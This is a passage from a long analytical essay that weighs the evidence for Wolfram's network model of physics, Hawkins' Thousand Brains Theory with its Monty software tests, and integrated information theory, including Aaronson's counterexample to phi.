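Harlow and Wolfram also disagreed about credit. Harlow said that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and John Conway had shown long before Wolfram that simple rules can produce complex behaviour. Wolfram maintained that he was the first to see, in the 1980s, that the complexity could be virtually unlimited. This dispute matters for Wolfram's reputation but has no bearing on whether space is a network.

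Several critics objected to how Wolfram released the project. Sean Carroll said it was hard to expect physicists to work through hundreds of pages of new theory when no shorter papers, seminars or conference talks had prepared them for it. He suggested short papers on specific problems instead. The cosmologist Katie Mack said Wolfram should not be able to bypass formal peer review, and that physicists could give more useful feedback on work in a familiar format. Wolfram answered that he doesn't believe in anonymous peer review, which he called "corrupt".

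The project offered open review after publication instead. On the Wolfram Physics Project's *Peer Review* page for the 448-page paper, readers can choose to see only reviewers with, for example, a physics doctorate or a professorship. This can show readers how qualified a reviewer is, but it doesn't give a busy specialist a reason to read such a long paper. Carroll's advice seems better. Piskunov's correction about causal invariance, for instance, needed only a three-letter system, which a reader can check in a minute.

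Some physicists objected mainly to Wolfram's use of money and publicity. Gizmodo quoted Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who refused to give time to somebody who ignored standards she had to follow. That is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but it is not evidence about the model. Carroll had called the proposal "cool and fun" while warning that most bold ideas are wrong, and he later interviewed Wolfram on his podcast.

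### What could prove the framework wrong?

In *How could your model be proved wrong?*, Wolfram (2020) says that observations could refute any particular rule, for example if it predicted particles that do not exist. But he considers the overall framework less testable by experiment, and compares testing it to trying to refute calculus as a way of describing nature. This is reasonable for a framework, but the comparison weakens his larger claim that space is a hypergraph. Physicists use calculus in theories that contradict each other, so its usefulness does not show that any of them is true. Similarly, the usefulness of hypergraphs would not show that space is one.

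Wolfram does name hypercomputation as one thing the framework rules out. A hypercomputer could solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop. He admits it is unclear how people could set up such a machine or interpret its results. Most physicists already doubt that one is possible, so failing to find one would not favour his theory over others.

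At the launch, Gorard made a more surprising prediction, that P equals BQP after suitable coarse-graining. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. Coarse-graining means grouping together states that an observer can't tell apart. Most specialists expect the two classes to differ, partly because quantum computers could factor large numbers efficiently and nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer.

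Whether P equals BQP is still an open question, and laboratory experiments cannot settle it, because mathematicians define both classes without reference to what space is made of. A proof that they are equal would fit any theory that agrees with quantum mechanics, so it would do little to favor Wolfram's. A proof that they differ would be a problem for Gorard's reasoning, but he could still argue about which kind of coarse-graining was suitable. Wolfram took a greater risk in 2002, when he suspected that the expected speed of quantum computers came from idealizations in the theory. Engineers can test that suspicion by building larger quantum computers.

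In *Where's the evidence for Wolfram Physics?*, a later interview on The Last Theory, a podcast about the project, Gorard discussed four kinds of physical effect that might distinguish the model from existing theories. The table compares these effects with short student research projects from the Wolfram summer and winter schools.

| Suggested effect | Where it might appear | Student projects |
|---|---|---|
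| The number of dimensions fell as the universe developed | The large-scale structure of the universe | Early-universe cosmology, 2021 |
| The number of dimensions varies from place to place | The rotation of galaxies and the travel of light | Light in 2022, galaxies in 2023 |
| Space consists of separate points | Small departures from Einstein's equations, for instance around black holes | Gravitational waves and black hole mergers, 2024 |
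| Entanglement can spread only up to a maximum speed | Very dense matter, where this speed may no longer exceed that of light | Maximum entanglement speed, 2022 |

These are places to look, but none of them yet gives a figure that an experiment could contradict. One obstacle is that the distance between neighbouring points in the project's model of space is unknown. Wolfram (2020), in *Does your theory make predictions?*, acknowledges that this leaves the scale of the effects unknown. If an experiment finds nothing, the points may be closer together than it could detect. In a one-year update in 2021, Wolfram wrote that the project was "on a path" to direct experimental predictions, but that it would be hard to find any that present-day experiments could test.

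The host of the podcast The Last Theory, who is sympathetic to the project, acknowledged in *Why scientific theories need not make predictions* that the model did not yet make any predictions that differ from those of relativity and quantum mechanics. No later title on the project's publication list mentions one. The host argues that no theory makes predictions when it is first formulated. New theories do need time, but du Toit was already checking continental drift in South America eleven years after Wegener proposed it. Wolfram's network is more than twice that old, counting from the 2002 book, although the present version dates only from 2020.

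### Who works on it now

Gorard did most of the detailed derivations. In 2020 he was a doctoral student at Cambridge and a consultant to Wolfram's company. His newest papers on the project's list are from 2023. Wolfram's essays on the list from 2024 and 2025 are about time, machine learning, biological evolution and formal proof, so his attention has spread well beyond the search for a rule.

Other research continues at the Wolfram Institute, where Xerxes Arsiwalla and Hatem Elshatlawy work on the mathematics of multiway systems. The schools also bring in new researchers. Furkan Semih Dündar, who also has posts at two Turkish universities, worked on a quantum theory of circular strings of letters at the 2025 winter school. By December he was first author of the paper on quantum gates, which uses such strings. The list has 20 student projects from the two schools in 2025, though several are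 on other subjects.

Gorard's launch paper on quantum mechanics appeared in *Complex Systems*, a journal that Wolfram founded in 1987. Publication there is weaker evidence of outside approval than publication in a journal with no connection to him. Some later work has appeared elsewhere, such as Arsiwalla and Gorard's *Pregeometric Spaces from Wolfram Model Rewriting Systems as Homotopy Types*, which the *International Journal of Theoretical Physics* published in 2024. That paper concerns how geometric spaces can be built from rewriting systems, so a referee could approve it without believing that the universe works this way.

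The project also asks for sponsorship and donations, and it has attracted at least one outside grant. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Computational Metaphysics* page lists a $169,680 award to the Wolfram Foundation for work from December 2025 to December 2027. The team, led by Carlos Zapata-Carratala, is to build computer models of ideas such as causality, time and observation, using the ruliad as a setting. It expects to produce six to eight software tools and three to five peer-reviewed papers. The grant supports philosophical research, so it does not imply a judgment that Wolfram's physics is correct. Wolfram wrote the essay *What Ultimately Is There?* partly to start discussions with philosophers under the grant, and in it he says he hopes to move metaphysics from philosophy into science.

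Not all outside responses have been critical. According to Mindplex's *Stephen Wolfram’s new physics could actually work* (2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described the project as a theory of everything that could actually work. This judgment is about the project's potential, so it is compatible with Harlow's view that the project has not yet produced numbers.

### Acceptance, pursuit and the mathematics

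There is no good case for accepting Wolfram's theory at present. A physicist who accepted it would still need existing theories for every calculation about real particles, because nobody has a rule that produces those particles. The theory also has to combine its accounts of relativity and quantum mechanics in a single rule. Until somebody does this, success with each separately is little evidence that both can be true of the same universe.

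Pursuing the project is easier to justify, particularly for people who already know the methods and are paying for their own work. A funder of physics would do better to support one narrow problem than the whole search. For example, a team could try to find a causal invariant rule from which Alice and Bob's 85.4 percent limit follows, without choosing the weights by hand. Success would answer much of Aaronson's criticism, while a proof that no rule of a certain kind can do it would let researchers stop searching among rules of that kind. Most physicists can reasonably leave this work to others, just as most geologists in the 1930s could leave continental drift to du Toit and Holmes.

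The mathematics has the best prospects because it does not depend on the physics being right. Gorard, Namuduri and Arsiwalla's *ZX-Calculus and Extended Hypergraph Rewriting Systems I* (2020) restates the model using double-pushout rewriting, an established algebraic method for describing changes to graphs. This lets specialists in rewriting use or correct the results without learning Wolfram's terminology. In his 2021 update, Wolfram suggested that the project's methods might simulate black holes more efficiently than standard programs. Programmers can check this by comparing the speed and accuracy of both on the same problems.

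## Hawkins' Thousand Brains Theory, tested in brains and in software

Jeff Hawkins' theory of the brain is easier to test than Wolfram's physics, because it concerns cells that biologists can already record from and places them in particular layers of the cortex. Hawkins is an engineer who designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and then turned to neuroscience. He calls his theory the Thousand Brains Theory because it holds that the brain has hundreds or thousands of separate models of each familiar object, such as a coffee cup.

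### The repeated column

The neocortex is a sheet of tissue about 2.5 millimetres thick that covers most of the human brain and handles vision, touch, language and planning. Anatomists divide it into six layers, and the layers and connections are similar even in regions that do very different jobs. In 1978 the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle inferred that all regions perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in their inputs. He proposed that the repeated unit is the cortical column, a small patch running through all the layers, whose cells respond to the same bit of skin or the same part of the visual field.

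Mountcastle did not work out what a column does. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) proposed an answer in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning…*, based on a thought experiment. Suppose you reach into a black box and touch a coffee cup with one finger. One touch is rarely enough to identify it, but after several you know what it is and can predict what the finger will feel next. To do that, your brain needs to know where the finger is on the cup. If you use several fingers, each touches a different place, so your brain needs a location for each. They concluded that every column calculates the location of its own input relative to the object, even in regions such as the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the neocortex.

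The thought experiment shows that some part of the brain tracks each fingertip, but not that every column does. It gives even less support to the idea that columns for language or mathematics do something similar. For that, Hawkins relies on Mountcastle's argument that similar anatomy implies similar function.

### Grid cells and 20 to the power of 10 locations

In 2005 neuroscientists reported cells in rats that track location in much the way Hawkins' theory requires. These grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, an older region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places in a room, which form a regular triangular lattice. The cells update as the animal moves, even in the dark, so they must use information about its movements.

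A grid cell module is a group of grid cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. One module cannot identify a location because its pattern repeats, but several modules together can. If one module repeats every 3 steps along a corridor and another every 4, the first cannot distinguish step 1 from step 4, but the second can. Together they go through 3 × 4 = 12 combinations before repeating.

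Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, give the example of 10 modules that can each mark 20 positions. One module has 20 states, two have 20 × 20 = 400, and ten have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. If one cell marked each position, this would take only 200 cells. The 10 trillion is a maximum, because combinations repeat sooner when modules have related spacings. In the corridor, modules that repeat every 4 and 6 steps give only 12 combinations, not 4 × 6 = 24. It is also uncertain how many modules a neuron can read at once.

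The theory needs this many combinations because every object gets its own set of location codes. When an animal enters a new room, each module starts from an effectively random position, so the codes for that room are very unlikely to match those for any other. Hawkins proposes that the neocortex does the same for objects, so that the code for a point on the rim of a cup identifies both the point and the cup.

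### How a column recognizes an object

In *Locations in the Neocortex*, Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019) built a computer model of a single column that works this way. Suppose it has learned a cube and a wedge, which share some features.

1. The finger touches a corner. Cells in layer 4, the main input layer, respond to the corner, and cells in layer 6 activate every location where the column has met that corner before. Some are on the cube and some on the wedge.
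2. The finger moves, and the layer 6 cells shift all these candidate locations by the same movement.
3. Each shifted location leads to a prediction of what the finger will feel there.
4. The finger touches the object again, and the candidates that predicted the wrong feature drop out. If only a location on the cube remains, the column has recognized the cube.

Cells in layers 2 and 3 represent the object itself, so their activity should stay the same while the finger moves. A column learns a new object by storing which features occur at which locations, so it can learn objects much larger than the patch of skin it receives input from.

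Columns speed up recognition by voting through long connections between object cells in different columns. If one column's evidence fits a cup or a bowl and another's fits a cup or a can, both settle on the cup. Voting can also work between vision and touch, because a column for the eye and one for the finger can agree on the object even though they sense different features at different places.

In one of the 2017 simulations, a single column needed 11 touches to identify an object, while three columns together needed four. A column with 2,400 input cells and 4,096 output cells recognized up to 400 objects without error. But each object was an artificial list of ten features, and the program supplied the locations. Lewis and colleagues made their model calculate the locations, but they gave it movements already expressed relative to the object, so it did not have to work out the object's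 orientation.

### Which predictions belong only to this theory

The table lists the main predictions of the 2017 and 2019 papers. In most rival theories, the cortex is a hierarchy in which early regions detect simple features, such as edges, and later regions combine them into objects. In another rival theory, predictive coding, the cortex mainly passes on the errors in its predictions. Predictive coding is closely linked to the free energy principle.

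| Prediction | Paper | Do rival theories expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some cells in sensory regions stay active while a sensor moves over a familiar object | 2017 | In later regions, but not usually in the first ones |
| Each object activates few cells, and different objects activate mostly different ones | 2017 | Yes, many do |
| Activity is steadier in layers 2 and 3 than in layers without long connections | 2017 | Largely, since combining many inputs has the same effect |
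| Fewer cells in these layers are active as the evidence for one object grows | 2017 | Largely, since predictive coding also expects less activity |
| Recognition slows down if the long connections stop working | 2017 | Yes, if neighbouring columns supply context |
| Layer 4 cells respond to features at particular places on an object, in every region | 2017 | Only in simple cases |
| A single column can learn complete objects | 2017 | No |
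| Layer 6 of every column contains grid cells | 2019 | No |
| Layer 5 contains displacement cells, which represent the step from one location to another | 2019 | No |
| Grid cells in the second visual region, V2, have wider spacing than those in the first, V1 | 2019 | No, though they expect V2 cells to respond to larger areas |
| Every column represents the orientation of its sensor relative to the object | 2019 | No |

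Five of these eleven predictions would clearly favour the theory if experiments confirmed them. They are also among the hardest to test. An experimenter has to record from a known layer in an awake animal while it explores an object it has already learned, and track exactly where its paw, whisker or gaze is on the object.

A simple case of the layer 4 prediction was already known. In 2000 researchers described border ownership cells in the visual cortex, which respond differently to an edge depending on which side the object is on. The 2017 paper explains these cells, but other researchers had already explained them with a separate layer of cells that groups edges into objects. Finding the same behaviour in V1 for complicated three-dimensional objects would be much better evidence for Hawkins' theory.

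### Evidence for grid cells in the neocortex

In 2017 Hawkins had no direct evidence of grid-like cells in cortical columns. By 2019 he and his colleagues could cite several studies, most of which used functional MRI, which measures blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The axes of a grid cell's lattice are 60 degrees apart, so the total activity of many such cells should rise and fall six times as a person's direction of movement turns through a full circle. In 2010 Doeller, Barry and Burgess found this pattern in people moving around a virtual arena. In 2016 Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens found it in people watching a picture of a bird whose neck and legs changed length, which amounts to moving through a two-dimensional space. Both teams found the pattern in parts of the neocortex as well as in the entorhinal cortex. The 2019 paper also cites a study by Julian and colleagues, but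 its main result is for the entorhinal cortex, so it gives less support for grid-like cells in the neocortex.

Each MRI measurement combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it cannot show whether one column contains grid cells or which layer they are in. The pattern might also come from signals that the entorhinal cortex sends to the neocortex. Recordings from single neurons avoid the first problem. In 2013 Jacobs and colleagues recorded from surgical patients playing a navigation game and found some cells with grid-like firing, including some in the frontal cortex.

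The most relevant recordings come from rats. In a 2018 preprint, Long and Zhang reported grid cells and several other kinds of location cell in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. They recorded with tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires, while the rats searched for food in an enclosure. Hierarchical theories give no reason to expect grid cells in this part of the cortex, so the result fits Hawkins' theory better than its rivals. However, the cells tracked the rat's position in the enclosure, while the theory requires cells that track the position of a whisker or paw on an object. Even a perfect replication would not show that such cells exist.

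The preprint was about two months old when Hawkins and colleagues cited it, so other laboratories had had little time to try to replicate its findings. Later papers do not treat the question as settled. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025, revised August 2026) still describes grid cells in layer 6 as a prediction.

The anatomy fits the theory quite well. In the cat's visual cortex, about 45 percent of the connections onto layer 4 cells come from layer 6, and less than 10 percent carry input from the senses. Layer 4 also sends many connections back to layer 6. The two layers should be connected this way if layer 6 supplies the location of each feature, as the theory holds. But Hawkins and his colleagues chose layer 6 because of these connections, so the match is an accommodation of known anatomy rather than a successful prediction.

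Some results count against parts of the theory. The 2017 paper suggests that layers 5 and 6 may contain a second copy of the recognition circuit, with layer 6 receiving the input and passing it to layer 5. It also acknowledges that Constantinople and Bruno found layer 5 cells that often fire at the same time as layer 6 cells or slightly earlier, which does not fit that order. A broader difficulty is that grid cells recorded in flying bats and in rats climbing through a three-dimensional frame, in work published in 2021, did not show the regular lattice of firing locations seen on a flat floor. Most objects are three-dimensional, so the simple calculation with repeating modules may not work for them. This does not refute the theory, because several two-dimensional modules could still encode a three-dimensional location together.

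### Are columns real units?

Neuroscientists have disputed the importance of columns for decades. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the cortical column "a structure without a function". One of their reasons was that some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye in the visual cortex and others have hardly any, yet there is no known difference in how well they see.

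Hawkins' theory does not depend on those columns. He and his colleagues accept that most of the cortex varies continuously, and that columns with clear edges, such as those for single whiskers in the rat, are unusual. Their model only requires that neighbouring patches of cortex receive different input and each contain the whole circuit. In 2019 they called the column "a convenience of nomenclature" and gave it an area of about one square millimetre. The 2025 paper gives a diameter of 300 to 600 micrometres, which makes the area about 4 to 14 times smaller.

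This answers Horton and Adams, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If a patch of one size does not learn whole objects, a supporter can say the real column is larger. A better test would compare the circuits in different regions, because the theory would be in doubt if some region lacked a circuit that every column is supposed to have. The motor cortex, for example, has such a thin layer 4 that anatomists long thought it had none, though later studies found cells there with the usual layer 4 connections.

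### The objection from hierarchy

Cells in V1 respond well to edges at particular angles. Cells in later regions respond to curves and more complicated shapes, and some further along respond to whole objects. This is good evidence for a hierarchy, and image-recognition software built on the same principle works very well. Yet Hawkins claims that columns in V1 already contain models of complete objects.

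The 2019 paper replies that V1 may represent an object through the combined activity of many cells, each of which also helps represent many other objects. An experimenter recording from one cell would then see only a response to an edge. This is possible, but it means most of the classic recordings cannot distinguish between the two theories.

Hawkins and colleagues gave a fuller reply in 2025, arguing that the cortex is a heterarchy, in which regions work in parallel as well as in sequence. Both V1 and V2 receive input from the eyes through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. As far as anyone knows, every column also sends signals to parts of the brain that control movement. The first regions for vision, hearing and touch have direct connections with one another. These connections would be of little use if the regions represented only simple features, since you can predict almost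 nothing about a sound from seeing an edge, whereas seeing a cup helps you predict what your fingers will feel.

These connections show that the cortex is not a simple chain, a conclusion other neuroscientists have reached without adopting Hawkins' theory. But the connections do not show that V1 models whole objects. As evidence that it does, the 2025 paper cites studies in which researchers could identify complex objects from activity in early sensory regions. The usual explanation is that later regions recognize the object and send the information back. Hawkins and his co-authors answer that border ownership signals, which indicate which side of an edge an object lies on, appear too quickly to come from feedback alone. That is a reasonable argument that early regions help determine border ownership, but it falls well short of showing that they model a whole object, such as a cup.

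Another difficulty is that people with damage to the later visual regions that identify objects can lose the ability to recognize things by sight, even if V1 is intact. If V1 could recognize a cup by itself, one might expect them to keep some of that ability. The 2017 paper suggests that V1 may recognize only things that cover a small part of the retina, such as a small printed letter. Later regions would then do most everyday recognition, and the theory would differ less from the hierarchical view.

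The new version of the theory also gives the hierarchy a different job, connecting objects with their parts. When you look at a logo on a cup, V1 might represent the logo while V2 represents the cup. In 2019 Hawkins and his colleagues had proposed that displacement cells in layer 5 store the logo's position as a single step from one object to the other. They later realized that this could not describe a bent logo, because its parts are displaced by different amounts. In the 2025 version, columns learn the connection one location at a time, and layer 5 converts movements from the object's orientation to the body's. Displacement cells, one of the five distinctive predictions in the table, have therefore lost their original purpose because of a thought experiment rather than a brain recording.

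The 2025 paper also addresses the problem of orientation, which Lewis and colleagues left open. You can still read a line of text with your head tilted by 20 degrees, although the image on your retina has rotated. The paper proposes that the thalamus rotates the image back. Each relay cell there would receive inputs from several retinal cells but pass on only one input at a time, and signals from layer 6 would control which one.

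The authors say they worked out that relay cells must have several inputs before they learned that Hammer and colleagues had reported this in 2015. This is stronger evidence than fitting the theory to a fact they already knew, but having several inputs does not show that a cell switches between them. Sauvan and Peterhans found in 1999 that some cells in V1 of rhesus monkeys kept responding to the same edge when the researchers tilted the animal. The monkey's sense of balance might explain this without any knowledge of objects.

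The proposal leads to a risky prediction. Neuroscientists generally assume that a V1 cell prefers edges at a fixed angle on the retina. Hawkins and his co-authors predict that when an animal looks at a familiar object, the preferred angle will turn with the object, but stay fixed for a plain pattern of stripes. Border ownership cells are good cells to test because researchers already know how to find them. A 2021 study by Franken and Reynolds gives partial support, but it used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

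### Monty, software built on the theory

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Hawkins' company, has built a program called Monty, named after Mountcastle. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested it in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) on computer models of 77 household objects, such as a mug, a fork and a cracker box. A simulated camera sees only a small patch of one object at a time. It measures the patch's colour, distance, direction and curvature, and then moves.

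Monty stores each object as a set of such measurements at points in a three-dimensional space. The researchers train it on every object from 14 angles, supplying the object's name and orientation. To recognize an object, Monty keeps a list of hypotheses, each specifying an object, its orientation and a location on it. After each movement, it raises the scores of hypotheses that predicted the new measurement well and lowers the scores of those that predicted the wrong shape. A wrong colour never lowers a score, so Monty relies mainly on shape. It stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead, or after a fixed number of steps, for example 500.

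| Test | Objects named correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| With added sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new orientations and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Random guessing would be right 1.3 percent of the time. The orientation errors cover only the objects that Monty identified correctly. Monty can also choose its next movement by finding where its two best hypotheses differ most, such as where a mug would have a handle and a soup can would not. In one test this raised accuracy only from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and reduced the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. Voting between several modules, Monty's equivalent of columns, reduced the number of steps much more, with little change in accuracy.

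Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, a common type of neural network for images, using the same few training views. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50 percent correctly and a transformer trained from scratch about 30 percent. A transformer already trained on 14 million other images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was worse at judging their orientation. When the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, Monty still recognized the earlier ones, but the transformer mostly did not. The pre-trained transformer needed about 528 million times as many calculations for training as Monty, though most of them were for general training useful for many other tasks.

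The comparison favored Monty in some ways. Its designers built three-dimensional geometry into it, while a transformer has to learn geometry from examples. The researchers also did not train the transformer on altered copies of the images, a standard way to help it learn from few examples. But the comparison also limited Monty, which had to look from a fixed position and could not choose its movements. Robotics researchers have long used similar methods that keep a list of possible positions and update it after each movement. The paper cites a 2014 robot system of this kind as the closest earlier work on the task. Testing Monty against that system would have shown more clearly what the ideas about columns add.

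Monty's tests covered only single, motionless objects in simulation. They did not include learning without labels, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world. Recognition also takes more computation with each object Monty learns.

Goria (2026), an outside researcher, has since dealt with part of one limitation in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*. Goria first moved Monty to a different simulator, where it identified 220 of 231 presentations (95 percent) of the 77 objects at familiar orientations. Goria then extended Monty to use an object's motion as evidence, and tested it on four boxes that looked identical but each had a heavy lump hidden in a different place. Ordinary Monty could not distinguish them and scored 25 percent, the rate expected by chance. After observing three throws, the extended version identified the box correctly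 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a separate physics program that read Monty's hypotheses only once.

The separate program reached 84 percent when it reread the hypotheses after every throw, so the physics did not have to be part of Monty. Without labels, the extended system also correctly identified four different boxes, but it counted four versions of a mustard bottle as nine. Goria founded a company that develops robot sensing, and so has a practical interest in the method whether or not it describes the brain.

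### Why working software says little about the brain

Monty recognizes objects without grid cells, cortical layers or anything that resembles a neuron. It stores locations as ordinary coordinates. Leadholm and colleagues say they were not aiming for biological realism at this level. The program shows that a system can recognize objects by moving a small sensor and tracking the sensor's location, but it can't show that the neocortex does so, let alone in every column.

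Vision transformers also recognize objects, and they are far more widely used than Monty. They process the whole image through a series of stages, so if success in software were good evidence about the brain, they would support the hierarchical view that Hawkins rejects.

Suppose, with invented figures, that good engineers would have a 90 percent chance of getting Monty to work if Hawkins is right about the brain and an 80 percent chance if he is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125, so someone who gave the theory a 10 percent chance before seeing Monty work should now give it about 11 percent. Failure would have been a little more informative, because it might have shown that the method leaves out something essential.

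Software would be better evidence about the brain if it made the same unusual mistakes as people, or if it led to measurements that biologists had not thought of making. For example, Goria predicts that some neurons respond to motion in a direction fixed relative to the object, so that their preferred direction turns with the object. Nobody has reported such cells for a single object's orientation. Goria acknowledges that finding them would also fit other theories that use coordinates attached to objects.

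### Hawkins' route and how neuroscientists responded

Hawkins made his money in handheld computers and used some of it to found the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in California in 2002. The institute later moved to the University of California, Berkeley. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to work out how the neocortex functions and build software on the same principles. He has written two popular books, *On Intelligence* (2004), with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, and *A Thousand Brains* (2021). *On Intelligence* described the cortex as a hierarchy that stores patterns and makes predictions, and Hawkins has since changed his mind about a central part of that account.

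Unlike Wolfram, who objects to anonymous peer review, Hawkins has published his main claims in ordinary journals. *Frontiers in Neural Circuits* published the 2017 paper and both 2019 papers, and *Neural Computation* published the Monty paper and the new version of the theory in 2026. The papers are of normal length, map each step onto known cells and connections, and list predictions. They also state what is missing. The 2017 paper, for instance, states that nobody knows how a column would calculate its location. A specialist can therefore criticize one part of the theory without first reading a book.

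Hawkins also has a commercial interest in the theory. Everyone who wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers worked for Numenta, which holds patents related to the work but lets researchers use the ideas for free for non-commercial purposes. The 2025 paper lists support from the Gates Foundation, a South Korean government programme, the Thousand Brains Project and Numenta. The outside funders evidently think the research is worth pursuing, but the Gates Foundation has no special expertise in cortical layers.

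Most neuroscientists have not adopted the theory. In 2025 Hawkins and colleagues wrote, much as they had in 2019, that models of the neocortex typically emphasize hierarchy. But several researchers have developed similar ideas. In 2019 Andrej Bicanski and Neil Burgess published a model that recognizes faces and objects using eye movements and grid cells, though it places the grid cells in the entorhinal cortex rather than in every column. In 2024 Rajesh Rao proposed a hierarchy in which every region of the neocortex combines sensing with movement. Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru argued in 2023 that neuroscientists overestimate the depth of the cortical hierarchy and neglect the cortex's connections with the rest of the brain.

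This work makes some of Hawkins' ideas more plausible, especially the importance of movement. It also means that evidence for those ideas no longer favours his theory over its competitors. His remaining distinctive claim is that every column has a location signal and learns complete objects. There is still little direct evidence for this, so accepting it would be premature.

Pursuing this theory is easier to justify than pursuing Wolfram's, because one laboratory could test a central claim with existing methods. It could train rats to explore a familiar object with their whiskers, record from layer 6 of the somatosensory cortex and then turn the object. If Hawkins is right, some cells should continue to track the whisker's location on the object, regardless of the whisker's position in the room. A negative result might not settle the matter because, according to the 2019 paper, orientation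 and other signals could be spread over many cells and so be hard to detect. A funder could therefore pay for an adversarial collaboration between Hawkins' group and a sceptical laboratory, who would first have to agree on how many cells to record.

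## Integrated information theory and the charge of pseudoscience

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), another grand theory of the mind, have already taken part in an adversarial collaboration. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduced IIT in 2004. It equates consciousness with a quantity called phi (Φ), which depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so it applies in principle to a grid of logic gates as well as to a brain. The researchers in the collaboration announced their first results in June 2023. Three months later, 124 scholars signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience.

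### From axioms to phi

Tononi starts with experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain and try to explain which of its processes produce experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the theory's current formal statement, treats the existence of experience as certain and adds five axioms about what every experience is like. Each axiom leads to a requirement on the system's cause–effect power, roughly the ability of its parts to influence one another.

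| Axiom | Claim about experience | Requirement on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | The system affects itself |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | The system's state has specific causes and effects |
| Integration | It is a single whole | Cutting the system into parts destroys some of its cause–effect power |
| Exclusion | It has definite limits | Only one of several overlapping systems counts |
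| Composition | It has a structure, such as a book to the left of a piano | Parts of the system have causes and effects that relate to one another |

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe how the calculation would work for any patch of matter.

1. Divide the patch into components, and choose their possible states and the length of a time step. Then work out how likely each past and future state is, given the present one.
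2. Cut the patch into parts in every possible way, and find how much of this information each cut destroys. If some cut destroys nothing, the patch is not a unified whole.
3. Compare the patch with every patch that overlaps it. Only the most integrated one is conscious.
4. For that patch, work out how its parts constrain one another's past and future states. The pattern of these constraints is the content of the experience, and Φ adds up the integrated information in it.
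5. Repeat all this for every other choice of components, states and time steps, and keep the choice that gives the highest values.

The third step means that a crowd is not conscious, because each person's brain is more integrated than the crowd. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, also deny consciousness to heaps of sand and to feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, but they accept that some very simple systems are slightly conscious. In their view, a digital computer would experience almost nothing even while faithfully simulating a human brain, because Φ depends on the physical machine, not the program.

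Barrett and colleagues add that, if IIT is right, conscious patches fill all of space, although most have almost no content. A heap of sand would then have no experience of its own, but something inside each grain would have a little. This is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists more or less everywhere.

The theory's axioms are less secure than the word "axiom" suggests. Barrett and colleagues regard the exclusion axiom as reasonable but admit that it is not obvious from introspection. Nobody has proved that Φ is the only quantity that satisfies all the axioms, so someone could accept them and still reject the formula for Φ.

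### What researchers measure instead of phi

Researchers have calculated Φ only for small model systems, never for a brain or any other real physical system. The formulas require that a system's next state depend only on its present one. In the usual descriptions of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is not well defined for brains. The amount of computation also grows very quickly with the size of the system. The number of ways to cut a system into two groups rises from 511 for 10 components to about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100.

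The best experiments inspired by IIT measure a substitute for integrated information. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response at the scalp. When people are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. The perturbational complexity index expresses this difference as a number, and doctors have used it to assess brain-injured patients.

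Some supporters call such measures approximations of Φ. Barrett and colleagues object that an approximation needs a known limit on its error, as Newton's theory of gravity has when engineers use it to calculate a rocket's path. The index is a proxy, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living. It supports what they call weak IIT, the idea that integration and variety in brain activity accompany consciousness in particular experiments. Strong IIT holds that consciousness is identical to the theory's quantities in every physical system. The index gives this claim little support because other theories of consciousness can explain the same results.

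### Aaronson's counterexample

In 2014 Scott Aaronson, the critic of Wolfram's physics, described very simple systems that would have more Φ than a human brain. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* uses a simplified version of Φ that is fairly easy to calculate. Aaronson divides the system into groups A and B, holds the starting values in B fixed, chooses those in A at random, and measures in bits how much the next values in B vary. He then repeats this with A and B swapped and adds the two results. Φ is this total for the division where it is smallest relative to the size of the smaller group.

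Suppose a system has two units that can each be on or off. If each keeps its own state, neither affects the other and Φ is 0. If each copies the other's state, one bit passes in each direction and Φ is 2 bits.

Now suppose the units hold numbers x and y from 0 to 4. At each step, x becomes x + y and y becomes x + 2y, and the count starts again from 0 after 4, so 3 + 4 gives 2. If y is fixed and x is random, the second unit's next value is equally likely to be any of the five numbers, which is log₂5, or about 2.32 bits. Fixing x and making y random gives the same figure for the first unit. Φ is therefore about 4.64 bits, which is all the information the two units can hold.

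Aaronson's system extends this rule to any number of units. As much information as possible crosses every division of the units. The rule only evaluates a polynomial, here x + yt at t = 1 and t = 2. CD and DVD players use the same mathematics to correct errors.

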